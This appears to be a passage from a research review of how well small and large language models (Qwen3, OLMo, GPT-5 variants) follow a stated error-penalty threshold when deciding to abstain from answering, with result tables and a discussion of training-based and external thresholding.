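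| Model | Abstained at t = 0.5 and 0.75, rule only | Same, with the "I abstain" line | Response to t when given the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8%, 6% | 90%, 91% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19%, 17% | 63%, 66% | 0.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5%, 6% | 95%, 94% | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40%, 36% | 97%, 98% | 0.25 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80%, 70% | 97%, 97% | 0.09 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66%, 67% | 79%, 80% | 0.13 |

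In all three families, the larger model was better at comparing a supplied probability with the threshold. This is the clearest sign in these studies that size helps models follow stated stakes, though some scores come from only 20 questions and the two OLMo 3 models are from different releases. The ability didn't carry over to the models' own answers, where tripling the penalty for errors raised abstention by at most three points at either size and in several cases lowered it.

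A good score isn't evidence of compliance either. With only the rule at t = 0.75, OLMo 2 32B was the only one of these six models to score better than it would have by abstaining on every question. But it abstained slightly less than at t = 0.5, so it resembles the indifferent model whose high threshold happens to suit the higher penalty.

In the supplied-probability test, the fitted threshold is the stated probability at which a model gave the answer half the time. For OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.55 at t = 0.5 to 0.64 at t = 0.75 and 0.68 at t = 0.9, so the model partly complied with the rule. For Tulu 3 8B, it fell from 0.11 to 0.07 to 0.05 over the same values of t, so the model answered more readily as the rule became stricter.

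The largest models may be able to do more than these small ones. Moon notes that when Kalai and colleagues gave the same kind of rule to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four abstained more as t rose. At t = 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored worse than a model that never answers. These four differ from Moon's models in training and developer as well as size, so size may not be why they adjusted to t.

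### Training the adjustment or applying it from outside

Training can make a model adjust how often it abstains to suit the stated threshold, but so far only roughly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At an unfamiliar threshold of 0.3, it answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when it was asked to reply in a few words, the share it answered at 0.75 rose back to 93%.

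Another option is to train a separate model for each penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that different penalties during training produced distinct patterns of abstention on logic puzzles. According to Moon, these specialised models did better than an external threshold at high penalties, while a single model that was given the penalty in its prompt responded weakly to it. A model that rarely abstains after training for one penalty might therefore have learned to be more cautious if trained for a different one.

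An operator can also apply the threshold outside the model, as in selective prediction. Moon did this with the models' own judgements of whether their answers were true, rescaled using labelled questions. The twelve versions then answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5 and 17% at 0.75, a shift of the kind that the prompts had not produced. But when the scale was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, the models did worse at 0.75 than if they had abstained on everything.

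Using an external threshold to decide when a model answers can change which size scores better. When GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano made their own decisions, mini's average score at high penalties, adjusted for the size of the penalty, was −0.54 and nano's was −0.69. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the best threshold to each model's stated confidence, mini's score rose to −0.09 and nano's to almost zero. Nano scored higher under this rule because its lower confidence made it abstain almost every time.
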